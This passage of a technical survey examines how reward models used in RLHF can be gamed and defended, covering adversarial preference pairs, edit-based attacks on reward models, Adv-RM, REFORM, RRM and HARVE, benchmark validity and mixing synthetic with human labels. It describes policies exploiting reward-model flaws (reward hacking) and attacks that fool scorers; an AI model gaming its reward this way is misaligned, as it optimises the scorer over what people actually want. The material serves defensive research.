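To test whether a stylistic cue remains, a developer can train a small classifier to predict the label from features such as length, punctuation and the frequency of common words, without the prompt or the facts in the response. If it is right on about 50% of new pairs, these features don't reveal the label. With 1,000 test pairs the margin of error is about 3 points, so a score of 58% would be evidence of a cue, but with 100 pairs it could be due to chance.

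A high result may only reflect the planted flaw. If that flaw is missing punctuation, then punctuation should predict the label, and discarding the pairs that the classifier gets right would remove the flaw from the training data. Testing each flaw separately and checking which features the classifier uses is more informative. Even when the result is low, a large reward model can pick up patterns that a small classifier misses. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the safest models came from pairs with moderate separability. When the classifier could barely separate the responses, the labels may have been inconsistent or the responses too similar in safety for a model to learn from them.

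## Measuring whether a reward model is harder to game

Retraining on adversarial pairs may remove the error they expose, but it may also teach the reward model to recognise the pairs, or replace one error with another. Developers have four ways to check:

- **Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs** shows whether retraining has damaged the reward model's judgment of everyday responses.
- **The gold-preference rate on fixed adversarial pairs** shows whether known errors remain.
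- **The attack success rate on the retrained model**, with the attack run again from scratch, shows whether the same method can still find errors, including new ones.
- **The true quality of a policy trained on the new scores**, as rated by people or an independent judge, comes closest to what developers care about. It also costs the most, and it depends on the policy and on how hard the developer optimises it.

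These measures can give different results. Suppose a reward model scores two wrong answers, the Sydney answer and a similar one about Melbourne, 1 point above "Canberra". The starting policy gives the Sydney answer once in 200 attempts and the Melbourne answer once in 2,000. After the developer adds pairs that reject the Sydney answer and retrains the reward model, it scores that answer below "Canberra" but still overrates the Melbourne one.

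| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Gold-preference rate on fixed pairs with the Sydney answer | 0% | 100% |
| Success rate of a new attack | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers from a lightly optimised policy (τ = 0.25) | 23% | 3% |
| Wrong answers from a heavily optimised policy (τ = 0.1) | 99% | 92% |

The last two rows use the idealised formula for reinforcement learning. The repair looks complete on the fixed pairs, but it appears to make no difference under the new attack, which finds the Melbourne answer. The policy results show that the repair helps a lot under light optimisation but very little under heavy optimisation.

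### Adv-RM barely changed accuracy but delayed gaming

Bukharin and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model on human-labelled pairs and another on the same pairs plus Adv-RM's attacks. They tested both on *RewardBench* (2024), a fixed collection of chosen and rejected responses for chat, reasoning and safety. Training on the attacks raised the overall score from 83.29 to 83.99.

That score averages four categories. The hard chat score rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, which is only 13 more correct answers out of 456, and the reasoning score rose from 89.4% to 90.7%. The ordinary chat and safety scores fell slightly. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to decide which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of either model.

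The other measures changed much more. New attacks, as judged by DeepSeek-R1, succeeded less often after each round of retraining. Policies trained on the repaired reward model's scores kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on the ordinary reward model's scores. With the ordinary reward model, the policy was best after about 80 steps.

The policy results come from 128 held-out prompts and three judge models: DeepSeek-R1, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. Adv-RM had already fooled the Nemotron model. Human ratings would be stronger evidence.

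In the simulated setting, where the gold score is known, the best policy from Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best from ordinary training. The main benefit was that quality didn't fall much when training continued past its peak. This is useful because real developers have no gold score and so can't tell exactly when to stop.

Bukharin and colleagues also compared Adv-RM with two ensembles and with RRM, the method that borrows answers from other prompts. One ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. The other also subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation, which penalizes responses whose scores vary more across the models. In the simulated setting, Adv-RM did as well as or better than all of these. With real preference data, policy training was most stable with Adv-RM, although RRM was a strong competitor.

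The ensemble penalty may add noise to policy training, because disagreement between reward models is only weakly related to the quality of ordinary responses. RRM's pairs may be too easy. When Bukharin and colleagues tried its borrowed answers as attacks on 128 prompts, none succeeded. RRM takes much less compute, though, because it needs no attacker, and a developer could use both methods.

### Which defences work against other attacks

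Adv-RM's results come from rerunning the same kind of attack. Tamber and colleagues asked whether training against one attack also protects a reward model from others. For most of their defences, they make a slightly damaged copy ỹ of each training response y and add a penalty if the copy scores higher:

$$L = L_{\text{pairs}} + w \, \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the original scores 2.0 and the damaged copy scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the copy scores 1.5, there is no penalty. Each damaged copy has a single edit, such as a typo, a gradient-guided token swap or an unrelated sentence, so making one takes far less computation than the 512-step searches used for testing.

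One defence, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the model's internal representations of the tokens in the direction that increases the loss, then trains on both the original and shifted versions. Another, paraphrase training, pushes the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, much like the matching term Wu and colleagues used.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model with each defence at medium strength. The first three columns of numbers give the average number of steps an attack needed, so higher is better. The next column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised the score. Development loss is the ordinary loss on pairs set aside for tuning.

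| Defence | Character and word changes | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences | Development loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% | 0.184 |
| Character and word changes | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% | 0.174 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% | 0.176 |
| PGD | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% | 0.174 |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% | 0.173 |
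| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% | 0.171 |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% | 0.177 |

Training on typos or gradient-guided swaps made the reward model harder to game with all three kinds of edit, including masked-model swaps, which neither defence used. Both defences did little against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness and helped moderately against the edits. Training on paraphrases gave the least protection, and making it stronger didn't reliably help.

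The combined defence was only slightly better against each attack than the best single defence for that attack, but it had the advantage of working against all of them. Strength also mattered. Gradient-guided training at high strength raised the three step counts to 403, 382 and 140, well above those of the combined defence at medium strength. However, 1.04% of inserted sentences still raised the score under gradient-guided training, so it couldn't fully replace the combined defence.

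Development loss would have been a poor basis for choosing among these defences. Paraphrase training had the lowest loss but protected least against edits, while the combined defence had the highest loss of the six and protected most.

Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies. The reward model with the strongest combined defence had a development loss of 0.158, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.157. Gemini 3 Flash still preferred responses from the policy trained with the defended model, by 46.5% to 42.5% with a small KL penalty and by 45.8% to 38.9% with a larger one, with the remaining comparisons tied.

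The losses differed by only 0.001, and the defended model was slightly more accurate on two benchmarks, at 67.1% compared with 66.9%. I would say the two reward models look the same on fixed pairs but train different policies. The medium-strength defence had better loss (0.154) and accuracy (67.8%), but its policies were not significantly better than those trained with the high-strength defence.

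Policies trained with the defended reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, but that alone probably doesn't explain why the judge preferred them. When Tamber and colleagues doubled the KL penalty for the policy trained with the undefended model, its win rate against the starting model fell from 55.5% to 52.5%, so restraining the policy without defending the reward model made it less useful. However, the significance tests account for chance differences between prompts but not between training runs, and no people judged the responses.

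A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily harder to attack. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model a score of 84.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama version 74.7. But using character and word changes, Tamber and colleagues needed an average of 215 steps to fool the larger model and 347 to fool the smaller one.

### REFORM under four kinds of rewriting

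Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the chosen responses in their test pairs. The rewrites capitalised or misspelled harmful words, repeated harmful phrases, or made the response verbose. Pathmanathan and Huang then measured the percentage drop in the number of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly. If a model gets 340 pairs right before the rewrites and 306 afterwards, the drop is 10%.

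On average, REFORM had smaller drops than both ordinary training and RRM, although it did slightly worse on capitalisation. The results appear only in charts, but the abstract of Pathmanathan and Huang's conference version gives an average improvement of 35% to 45%. If this means that the drop shrinks by that proportion, a 20% drop would become an 11% to 13% drop.

Accuracy on the unmodified pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance.

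These tests show that REFORM is robust to damage to good responses. But gaming usually involves bad responses that score too high, and the published formula for the drop leaves the rejected response unchanged. A reward model that gave every verbose response a high score would easily pass the verbosity test.

One published example suggests this concern is real. The chosen response is a short answer about the burka, and the rewrite turns it into a very long run-on sentence. The original reward model's score falls from 4.6 to -15.4, while the other published score, apparently from the retrained model, rises from 3.8 to 4.5. The original model's 20-point drop is excessive, but most readers would still prefer the short answer, so the retrained model seems to rank the two responses in the wrong order. Applying the same rewrites to rejected responses would show whether a policy could benefit from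 padding.

Pathmanathan and Huang also used the reward models in three ways to improve a policy on BeaverTails:

- **Best-of-16 sampling** gave slightly less harmful responses with REFORM, and they were about as readable.
- **PPO** also gave less harmful responses. The policy's wording became slightly more varied and its meaning slightly less so.
- **DPO**, trained on pairs of new responses that each reward model had labelled, again gave less harmful responses, but both kinds of variety fell slightly.

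All three tests used Gemini's harmfulness rating as the measure of usefulness. A policy that refused every request would get a perfect rating, so these results can't show whether REFORM kept the policy helpful. The PPO runs also used early stopping, which may have ended them before gaming became serious, so they are weaker evidence about gaming than Bukharin and colleagues' longer runs.

### Pairs selected because they fooled one model

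The choice of test pairs can make one of two equally accurate reward models look better than the other. Suppose models A and B each misorder 100 of 1,000 candidate pairs, and their errors are independent. A developer keeps the 100 pairs that A misorders and uses them as a test. A scores 0% by construction, while B misorders only about 10 of them and scores about 90%.

The same problem exaggerates the benefit of retraining. Some of A's errors come from lasting flaws, but others occur on pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores, so chance in training decides which one scores higher. Suppose 40 of the 100 pairs are near-ties. If the developer retrains A on the same data in a different random order, the new copy will get about half of those 40 right, and its score will rise from 0% to about 20% even though no flaw was fixed.

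To compare models fairly, a developer can select the test pairs without using any of those models' scores. For their attacks, Tamber and colleagues instead dropped every prompt that any of the compared models got wrong, so all the models started at 100% accuracy. But this removes the hardest prompts, where a policy might find errors without much searching.

To control for the effect of retraining, the developer retrains A on the original pairs alone, in a new random order, and compares this control model with the model also trained on adversarial pairs. In the example, only a score well above 20% would be evidence that the adversarial pairs helped.

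A small search budget can also exaggerate the benefit of retraining. For one of Tamber and colleagues' search models, training against typos seemed to reduce the attack success rate from 72% to 9% with a small budget, but with a larger one the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78%.

### Training and test pairs from one generator

The toy reward model from the section on filtering could fit one attacker's pairs in two ways. The first is to give more points for correctness, for example 2.5 for being correct and 0.5 for being long. The second is to keep the original 0.5 and 1.5 and subtract 3 points for the attacker's style. The table gives the margin in favour of the better response.

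| Test pair | Values correctness | Penalises the attacker's style |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" against the attacker's Sydney answer | +2 | +2 |
| "Canberra" against another writer's Sydney answer | +2 | -1 |
| The attacker's long, correct answer against another writer's one-word "Sydney" | +3 | -1 |

The developer can't distinguish these two solutions using new pairs from the attacker, like the one in the top row, no matter how many they collect. They can instead test on bad responses from a different writer and on good responses from the attacker, as in the other rows. A reward model that has learned only the attacker's style will fail both tests.

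REFORM's test partly follows this advice, since a Llama model wrote the test rewrites and Mistral policies wrote the training variants. But the flaws in the two sets overlap, because REFORM's published training examples also include verbose, capitalised and misspelled responses. A stricter test would also use a kind of flaw missing from training, as Tamber and colleagues did by testing each defence against other attacks.

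Training a new attacker reduces the problem because the attacker can learn to avoid a style that the reward model penalises. Some of the problem remains, since Adv-RM's attackers all start from the same Llama model, which may limit the styles and tricks they find.

### How well fixed tests predict policy quality

Training a policy for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a fixed test that predicts how good each policy will be. The original RewardBench made poor predictions for strong reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

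Later benchmarks are harder and reportedly predict policy performance better. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can ignore style. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as having about 1,330 prompts, each with three chosen and three rejected responses, written in a concise, a detailed and a heavily formatted style. Pairing each chosen response with each rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" comparisons, the chosen response has the simpler style, so a model that always prefers elaborate responses gets all three wrong. Even leading reward models struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between its scores and policy performance.

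RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. The reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, except in a category for questions with several correct answers. A model that ordered each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 73% of the prompts scored this way. This partly explains why leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark.

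Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, but they call the scores only a helpful signal for PPO. Policies trained with PPO could do much worse if the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, regardless of its score. A developer who picks the top model on the leaderboard may therefore get a worse policy than one who picks a lower-scoring model from the same line as the policy.

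Accuracy predicts policy performance weakly partly because it counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no harm during policy training and a few help. It proposes versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted policy performance better across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

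*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The models' accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained with them, while a score that also checked their reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. But the models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find.

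*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark predicts the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks do. These claims are hard to compare because, as Malik and colleagues point out, the correlation depends on which tasks researchers use to measure policy quality. An independent test of all the benchmarks on the same policies would be more convincing.

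Reward models that are more accurate on fixed pairs can still train worse policies. The clearest recent example is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

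With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. An untrained reasoning judge's policy was rated 542 at step 460, higher than the trained reasoning judge's. Yet the untrained judge agreed with the gold evaluator on only 60% of fixed pairs, compared with 83% for the trained one.

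The gold evaluator may have influenced this result. Like the judges that did better, it answers immediately, and it was trained the same way, so it may share some of their preferences. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody established whether people would agree with it about the policies' stories. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two groups of judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the result.

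Raychev and colleagues also found that earlier checkpoints of a reasoning judge could train better policies than later, more accurate ones. Choosing checkpoints by their scores on a fixed benchmark, as Bukharin and colleagues did, may therefore discard the ones that train the best policies.

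## Mixing synthetic and human-labelled pairs

A developer with a filtered batch of adversarial pairs still has to decide how many to train on. The reward model keeps its old error if there are too few, but it can learn the opposite error if there are too many, because a feature usually found in the preferred response in human-labelled pairs may nearly always be in the rejected response in adversarial ones. Bukharin et al. and Bo Liu et al. both compared different proportions of adversarial pairs, but the size of the training set changed along with the proportion, so their results are hard to interpret.

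### A reward model that sees only length

Write w for the adversarial share, the fraction of training pairs that are synthetic adversarial pairs. The training loss is an average over all pairs, so it splits into two parts:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{human}} + w\,L_{\text{synthetic}}$$

Suppose length is the only feature the reward model can see, and it gives the longer response b extra points. If the longer response wins a fraction p of all pairs, the loss is lowest when σ(b) = p, which means b = ln(p/(1 - p)). Now suppose that longer responses win 65% of the human-labelled pairs and 5% of the synthetic ones. In the mixture, they win

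$$p = 0.65(1-w) + 0.05w = 0.65 - 0.6w$$

| Adversarial share | Pairs that the longer response wins | Points for being longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 10% | 59% | +0.36 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 41% | -0.36 |
| 50% | 35% | -0.62 |

The preference for length disappears at w = 0.25 and reverses beyond it. A developer who made half of the pairs adversarial would get a reward model that favours short answers as strongly as the original favoured long ones.

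The neutral share depends on both datasets. If longer responses win a fraction p_h of the human-labelled pairs and p_s of the synthetic ones, it is

$$w^* = \frac{p_h - 0.5}{p_h - p_s}$$

The chosen response is longer in about 60% of pairs in the dataset that Liu, Xiong and colleagues started from when they built RRM. With the same synthetic pairs as before, that dataset's neutral share would be 18%. In the original example, the neutral share would rise from 25% to 50% if longer responses won 35% of the synthetic pairs instead of 5%. Developers can measure how often the longer response wins in both the human-labelled and synthetic pairs before training.

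The calculation leaves out every feature except length. Suppose the reward model gives *a* points for being correct as well as *b* points for being longer. In the human-labelled pairs, both answers are equally correct, and the longer one wins 65% of the time. In the synthetic pairs, a short correct answer beats a long wrong one 95% of the time. A reward model with *b* = 0.62 and *a* = 3.56 fits both sets perfectly, because σ(0.62) = 0.65 and σ(3.56 - 0.62) = σ(2.94) = 0.95. The same values fit any mixture of the two sets, so adding synthetic pairs neither removes nor reverses the preference for length. It only teaches the model to give correctness more weight than length. That is the better outcome if annotators value the extra detail, but if they are just biased towards length, the bias remains.

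Real reward models probably fall between these two cases. They can detect some errors, but where they can't, the adversarial pairs train them to favour shorter responses. They may also learn a separate rule for each source, favouring length in ordinary pairs and penalising the attacker's style in synthetic ones. A larger share of synthetic pairs would then only strengthen that penalty, without correcting the preference for length. The calculation also assumes that every label is right and that only the share of synthetic pairs matters, so 100 pairs would have the same effect as 100,000 at the same share.

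### Adding, replacing and splitting a budget

A developer can raise the adversarial share in three ways. They can add synthetic pairs to the human-labelled ones, replace some of the human-labelled pairs, or move part of a fixed budget from annotators to synthetic data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic pair for a chat assistant about one cent. At those prices, a developer with $13,000 could buy 10,000 human-labelled pairs, or change the mix like this:

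| Change | Human-labelled pairs | Synthetic pairs | Total | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2,500 synthetic pairs | 10,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 20% |
| Replace 2,000 pairs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Move 1% of the budget | 9,900 | 12,700 | 22,600 | 56% |

Adding synthetic pairs may improve the reward model because the dataset is larger, and replacing human-labelled pairs with synthetic ones may make it worse because human labels are lost. Splitting a budget between the two kinds changes the synthetic share, the total number of pairs and the number of human-labelled pairs. When synthetic pairs are this cheap, though, moving a little money to them is almost the same as adding pairs, since the developer gives up only 100 of the 10,000 human-labelled pairs.

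Adversarial pairs usually cost more than a cent each. An Adv-RM attacker takes 192 processor-hours to train before it produces a finished dataset, and the legal pairs in RewardHackBench required work from attorneys and law students. The budget might buy fewer synthetic pairs of this kind than human-labelled ones.

### Adv-RM did best with about 1,000 attacks

Bukharin and colleagues tested how many attacks to add to a reward model's original training pairs. They trained reward models with different numbers of attacks, trained a policy on each model's scores, and compared the policies' final quality. About 1,000 attacks gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. They suggest that the attacks are not very diverse, so adding many leads to overfitting.

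The result supports using a limited number of attacks, but other developers can't copy the proportion because the paper doesn't state how many pairs were in the original training set. Adding 1,000 attacks would make them 9% of the mixture if the original set had 10,000 pairs, but 1% if it had 100,000.

The experiment also used the simulated setting, so the only human annotator biases in the original labels were those that the gold reward model had learned. With human labels, more attacks might be useful because there would be more bias to correct.

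The decline may come from overfitting to repetitive attacks or from overcorrection, as in the length example, and the remedy depends on which. If the cause is overfitting, a developer could use more attacks as long as they come from different attackers. Switching attackers would not help with overcorrection if the new attacks exposed the same flaw, because they would do as much harm as the old ones.

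The second round of Adv-RM gives some support to the first explanation. It adds a new attacker's attacks to the earlier ones, and policies were generally best after two rounds. If the second round added about as many attacks as the first, the reward model had by then trained on about 2,000 attacks. But this result comes from a different experiment, which used real preference data instead of simulated labels.

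### Fine-tuning on the legal pairs

Liu, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned their eight reward models on the 157 adversarial legal pairs they had set aside for training, mixed with pairs from a general preference dataset. They tried three general pairs for every legal pair, and then five. The number of legal pairs stayed the same, so the total grew from 628 pairs to 942 and the legal share fell from 25% to 17%.

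The table gives the average percentage-point change in the gold-preference rate for the eight models. The worst flaws are the three or four that each model handled worst in the training pairs. The last column is for HARVE, which edits the reward model's final weights and uses no general pairs.

| Test | 3:1 mixture | 5:1 mixture | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst flaws | +5.7 | +7.3 | +24.0 |
| Other flaws | +0.8 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
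| Hard questions in RM-Bench | +0.2 | +0.6 | +5.3 |

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain for HARVE of 21.1 points on the worst flaws and a lead of 13.7 over the better fine-tuned models. Their results for the individual models average to 24.0 and 16.6 instead, but HARVE is far ahead with either set of figures.

The mixture with the lower adversarial share did better on all three tests. It also had 314 more general pairs, so three passes through the data updated the model about 180 times instead of about 120. Any of these differences could explain the result. A fair comparison would keep the total fixed, for example at 942 pairs with either 157 or 235 of them adversarial.

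Two of the eight models account for much of the improvement. RM-Mistral gained more than 16 points on its worst flaws with either mixture, and FsfairX gained 10 points with the 3:1 mixture and 14 with the 5:1 mixture. The other six gained an average of 3.2 points with the 3:1 mixture and 4.7 with the 5:1 mixture.

RM-Mistral also had the clearest side effect. On the test pairs where polished writing hides an error, its gold-preference rate was 71.5% before fine-tuning, 64.8% with the 3:1 mixture and 76.2% with the 5:1 mixture. None of these test pairs were about law, and the legal training pairs did not contain flaws of this kind. The drop could mean that the higher share of legal pairs in the 3:1 mixture taught RM-Mistral something too specific to those pairs, and that the extra general pairs in the 5:1 mixture prevented this. But this is one model, and the result could be due to chance.

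Many of the 157 legal pairs may have taught the models very little. Among the pairs with the flaws each model handled worst, between 21 and 48 fooled it, or only 3% to 8% of the 3:1 mixture. Some pairs with other flaws probably fooled the models too. A developer who reports an adversarial share should therefore also report how many of the adversarial pairs fool the target model.

### Editing the reward head

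HARVE uses the legal pairs without adding them to a training set. It edits the reward head, the list of weights u that turns a reward model's internal representation h of a response into a score:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

For each of a model's worst flaws, HARVE takes the pairs that fooled the model and averages the change in h from the good response to the flawed one. It then removes these directions from the reward head:

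$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \alpha P u$$

Here P keeps only the part of u that lies along the flaw directions, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the representation has two components, correctness and confident tone, with weights of 1 and 0.8. In the pairs that fooled the model, the flawed response is on average 0.5 lower in correctness and 1 higher in confident tone, so it scores 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3 points higher. With α = 1, the weights become 1.12 and 0.56, and the two responses tie. With α = 1.25, the weights become 1.15 and 0.50, and the good response leads by 0.075 points.

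The edit multiplies the flawed response's average lead in these pairs by 1 - α. Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely but only produces a tie, so α has to be greater than 1 for the good response to win on average. The strengths that Liu, Bo and colleagues selected for the eight models are consistent with this, as they all lie between 1.10 and 2.50. Performance falls again if the edit is too strong, so HARVE can also overcorrect, but a developer can try many values of α without retraining the model.

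HARVE's large lead doesn't show that training on adversarial pairs works poorly in general. Liu, Bo and colleagues froze the reward head during fine-tuning, so only the representations that feed into it could change. They fine-tuned every model with the same settings and few updates, but chose HARVE's strength separately for each model. HARVE also focused on the worst flaws and on the pairs that fooled the model, while fine-tuning used all 157 legal pairs. A closer comparison would train the reward head on the pairs that fooled each model and tune the strength of that training separately.

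The HARVE experiments also didn't train any policies on the edited scores, so it isn't known whether the edited reward models are harder to game. Retraining with Adv-RM has a smaller effect on fixed tests, but direct evidence shows that it delays gaming.

### Why RRM can use a much larger share

RRM, which borrows answers from other prompts, adds far more pairs than Adv-RM. Each original pair can produce 14 new ones, which would make up 93% of the training data if a developer used them all. After sampling and filtering, new pairs still made up about 71% of the final dataset. When Bukharin and colleagues compared RRM with their own method, they tried adding two, three and five times as many pairs as the original dataset contained. If these multiples count only the new pairs, they made up 67%, 75% and 83% of the training data.

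The length calculation suggests why such large shares don't have to cause overcorrection. Before filtering, the longer response is equally likely to win or lose in RRM's new pairs, so p_s = 0.5. Starting from data where longer responses win 60% of the time, a 71% share gives

$$0.29 \times 0.60 + 0.71 \times 0.50 = 0.53$$

The bonus for longer responses drops from 0.41 to 0.12. However many of these pairs the developer adds, longer responses still win at least half the pairs in the mixture, so the preference for length can't reverse. It could reverse if the developer instead added a batch of attacks that all have the same flaw.

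RRM's filter weakens this protection a little. It removes pairs that the original reward model already gets right with confidence. If that model favours length, it will tend to get pairs right when the longer response is the chosen one, so the chosen response should more often be the shorter one in the pairs that remain. In the final dataset, the chosen responses were indeed shorter than the rejected ones on average.

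RRM's original data already included many machine-made labels, so its multiples are not ratios of synthetic to human-labelled pairs. The largest source, UltraFeedback, was labelled by language models and supplied about 340,000 of the roughly 796,000 pairs in the source datasets. Liu, Xiong and colleagues report results for only one size of the expanded dataset, so their experiments don't show which multiple is best.

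### Splitting a budget between people and machines

Several studies compare mixtures more directly. Their synthetic pairs were not made to fool a reward model, so the results provide only indirect evidence about adversarial pairs.

Banerjee and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human-labelled or synthetic pairs. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO, so they did not use a reward model. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two candidate responses, and a larger model picked the better response by voting 32 times. The voting accounted for almost 99% of the cost of the helpfulness data.

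Synthetic data was much better value on a small budget, as measured by the policies' win rates against reference responses. For the helpfulness task, $1,000 bought 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, policies trained on synthetic pairs did at least as well as those trained on human-labelled ones. With $13,000 of human-labelled data, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than they had with any amount of synthetic data, but none did on summarisation.

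They then tried mixtures that cost $13,000 in total and spent between 95% and 99% of it on human-labelled data. These sound like mostly human mixtures, but most of the helpfulness pairs were synthetic:

| Money spent on human-labelled pairs | Synthetic share, helpfulness | Synthetic share, summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 56% | 40% |
| 95% | 87% | 78% |

No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better source alone. For example, Llama-3.1-8B won 52% to 56% of summarisation comparisons with the mixtures, 59% with only human-labelled pairs, and 72% with only synthetic pairs.

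Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing may dilute the better source. Losing human-labelled pairs can't explain much, because the 99% mixture still had 9,900 of the original 10,000. That mixture is close to adding 6,700 synthetic summaries to a fixed human-labelled set, and the policy did slightly worse than with the human-labelled set alone. The two sources may have taught different styles of summary that don't combine well. But each result is an average of only two training runs, so the gap between 56% and 59% could be due to chance, though the gap between 56% and 72% is much less likely to be.

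A developer using adversarial pairs needs to count pairs as well as dollars, because synthetic pairs are so cheap that spending 5% of a budget on them can make a human-labelled dataset nearly 90% synthetic. The experiments did not test the helpfulness mixtures most like Adv-RM's, in which a small number of synthetic pairs supplements a much larger human-labelled set. A 10% synthetic share would have taken only about $11 of the $13,000.

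### Learning a weight for each pair

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) studied reward models directly. Their human labels came from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the synthetic labels, they had Gemini 3 Flash choose between the two answers in pairs from the same site. Its choices matched the human labels 68% of the time.

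One study compared three reward models, trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, 110,000 Gemini-labelled pairs, and both sets together. When every pair had the same weight, the human-labelled set alone gave the lowest loss on test pairs. The combined set, which was 71% synthetic, did better than the Gemini-labelled set alone.

The result changed when each pair had its own weight. The method starts with equal weights and a small, trusted "target" set:

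1. Train the reward model for a while with the current weights.
2. Work out how the loss on the target set would change if each training pair had counted slightly more.
3. Raise the weights of pairs that would lower this loss, and reduce the weights of those that would raise it.
4. Repeat the process, restarting the reward model at regular intervals.

With learned weights, the combined set did better than either source alone. The mixture had therefore failed earlier partly because every pair was treated as equally useful. Some of the Gemini-labelled pairs evidently helped, even though they were less useful on average than human-labelled pairs.

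Learning the weights also helped with preferences from outside the training data. On mathematics, science and programming pairs, a reward model trained on about 155,000 human-labelled Arena pairs had a test loss of 0.66 with equal weights and 0.56 with learned weights. A reward model that scored every response the same would have a loss of 0.69, so the version with equal weights was barely better than guessing.

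Driss and colleagues also mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity. Weighting all the examples equally often made the reward model worse, especially when there were few ordinary pairs for each flagged one, and learned weights mostly restored its performance. "Adversarial" here refers to unreliable activity on the site, whereas a valid synthetic adversarial pair has the right label.

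This difference matters because learned weights could remove the benefit of adversarial pairs. In the length example, suppose the target set consists of ordinary human-labelled pairs, and the longer response wins in 65% of them. The loss on that set is lowest when the reward model gives 0.62 points for length, as it does when trained without adversarial pairs. The method would therefore push the adversarial pairs' weights towards zero, even if every label were correct. If longer responses won half the time in the target set, the method would instead give the adversarial pairs weights equivalent to a 25% share.

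A developer who wants to reduce gaming therefore needs a target set that includes verified adversarial pairs. The set may not need to be large. Driss and colleagues tried using up to 6,796 trusted mathematics, science and programming pairs for training, for learning the weights, or for both. At every dataset size they tried, test loss was lowest when they used 250 pairs to learn the weights and the rest for training. They did not test this with adversarial pairs.

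Selecting pairs automatically can also create a length bias. Driss and colleagues compared their method with others that estimate how useful each pair is and keep only the best. When these methods kept a small fraction of the data, they tended to keep pairs in which people had preferred the longer response. The researchers suggest that this taught the reward model to use length as a shortcut. In the length calculation, this selection raised p_h, so a developer would need a larger adversarial share to cancel the bias.

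Synthetic pairs can sometimes replace human-labelled preference pairs completely. The judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* did well on RewardBench without any human-labelled pairs. But that judge started as a large, capable language model, and a high RewardBench score doesn't show that the judge would be hard for a policy to exploit.

### An experiment that isolates the mix

None of these experiments shows how the adversarial share affects a reward model when everything else stays the same. A developer could find out by training two series of reward models that vary the adversarial share, one with the total fixed at 40,000 pairs and the other with the human-labelled set fixed at 20,000.

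| Adversarial share | Fixed total: human-labelled + adversarial | Fixed human set: human-labelled + adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40,000 + 0 | 20,000 + 0 |
| 5% | 38,000 + 2,000 | 20,000 + 1,053 |
| 10% | 36,000 + 4,000 | 20,000 + 2,222 |
| 25% | 30,000 + 10,000 | 20,000 + 6,667 |
| 50% | 20,000 + 20,000 | 20,000 + 20,000 |

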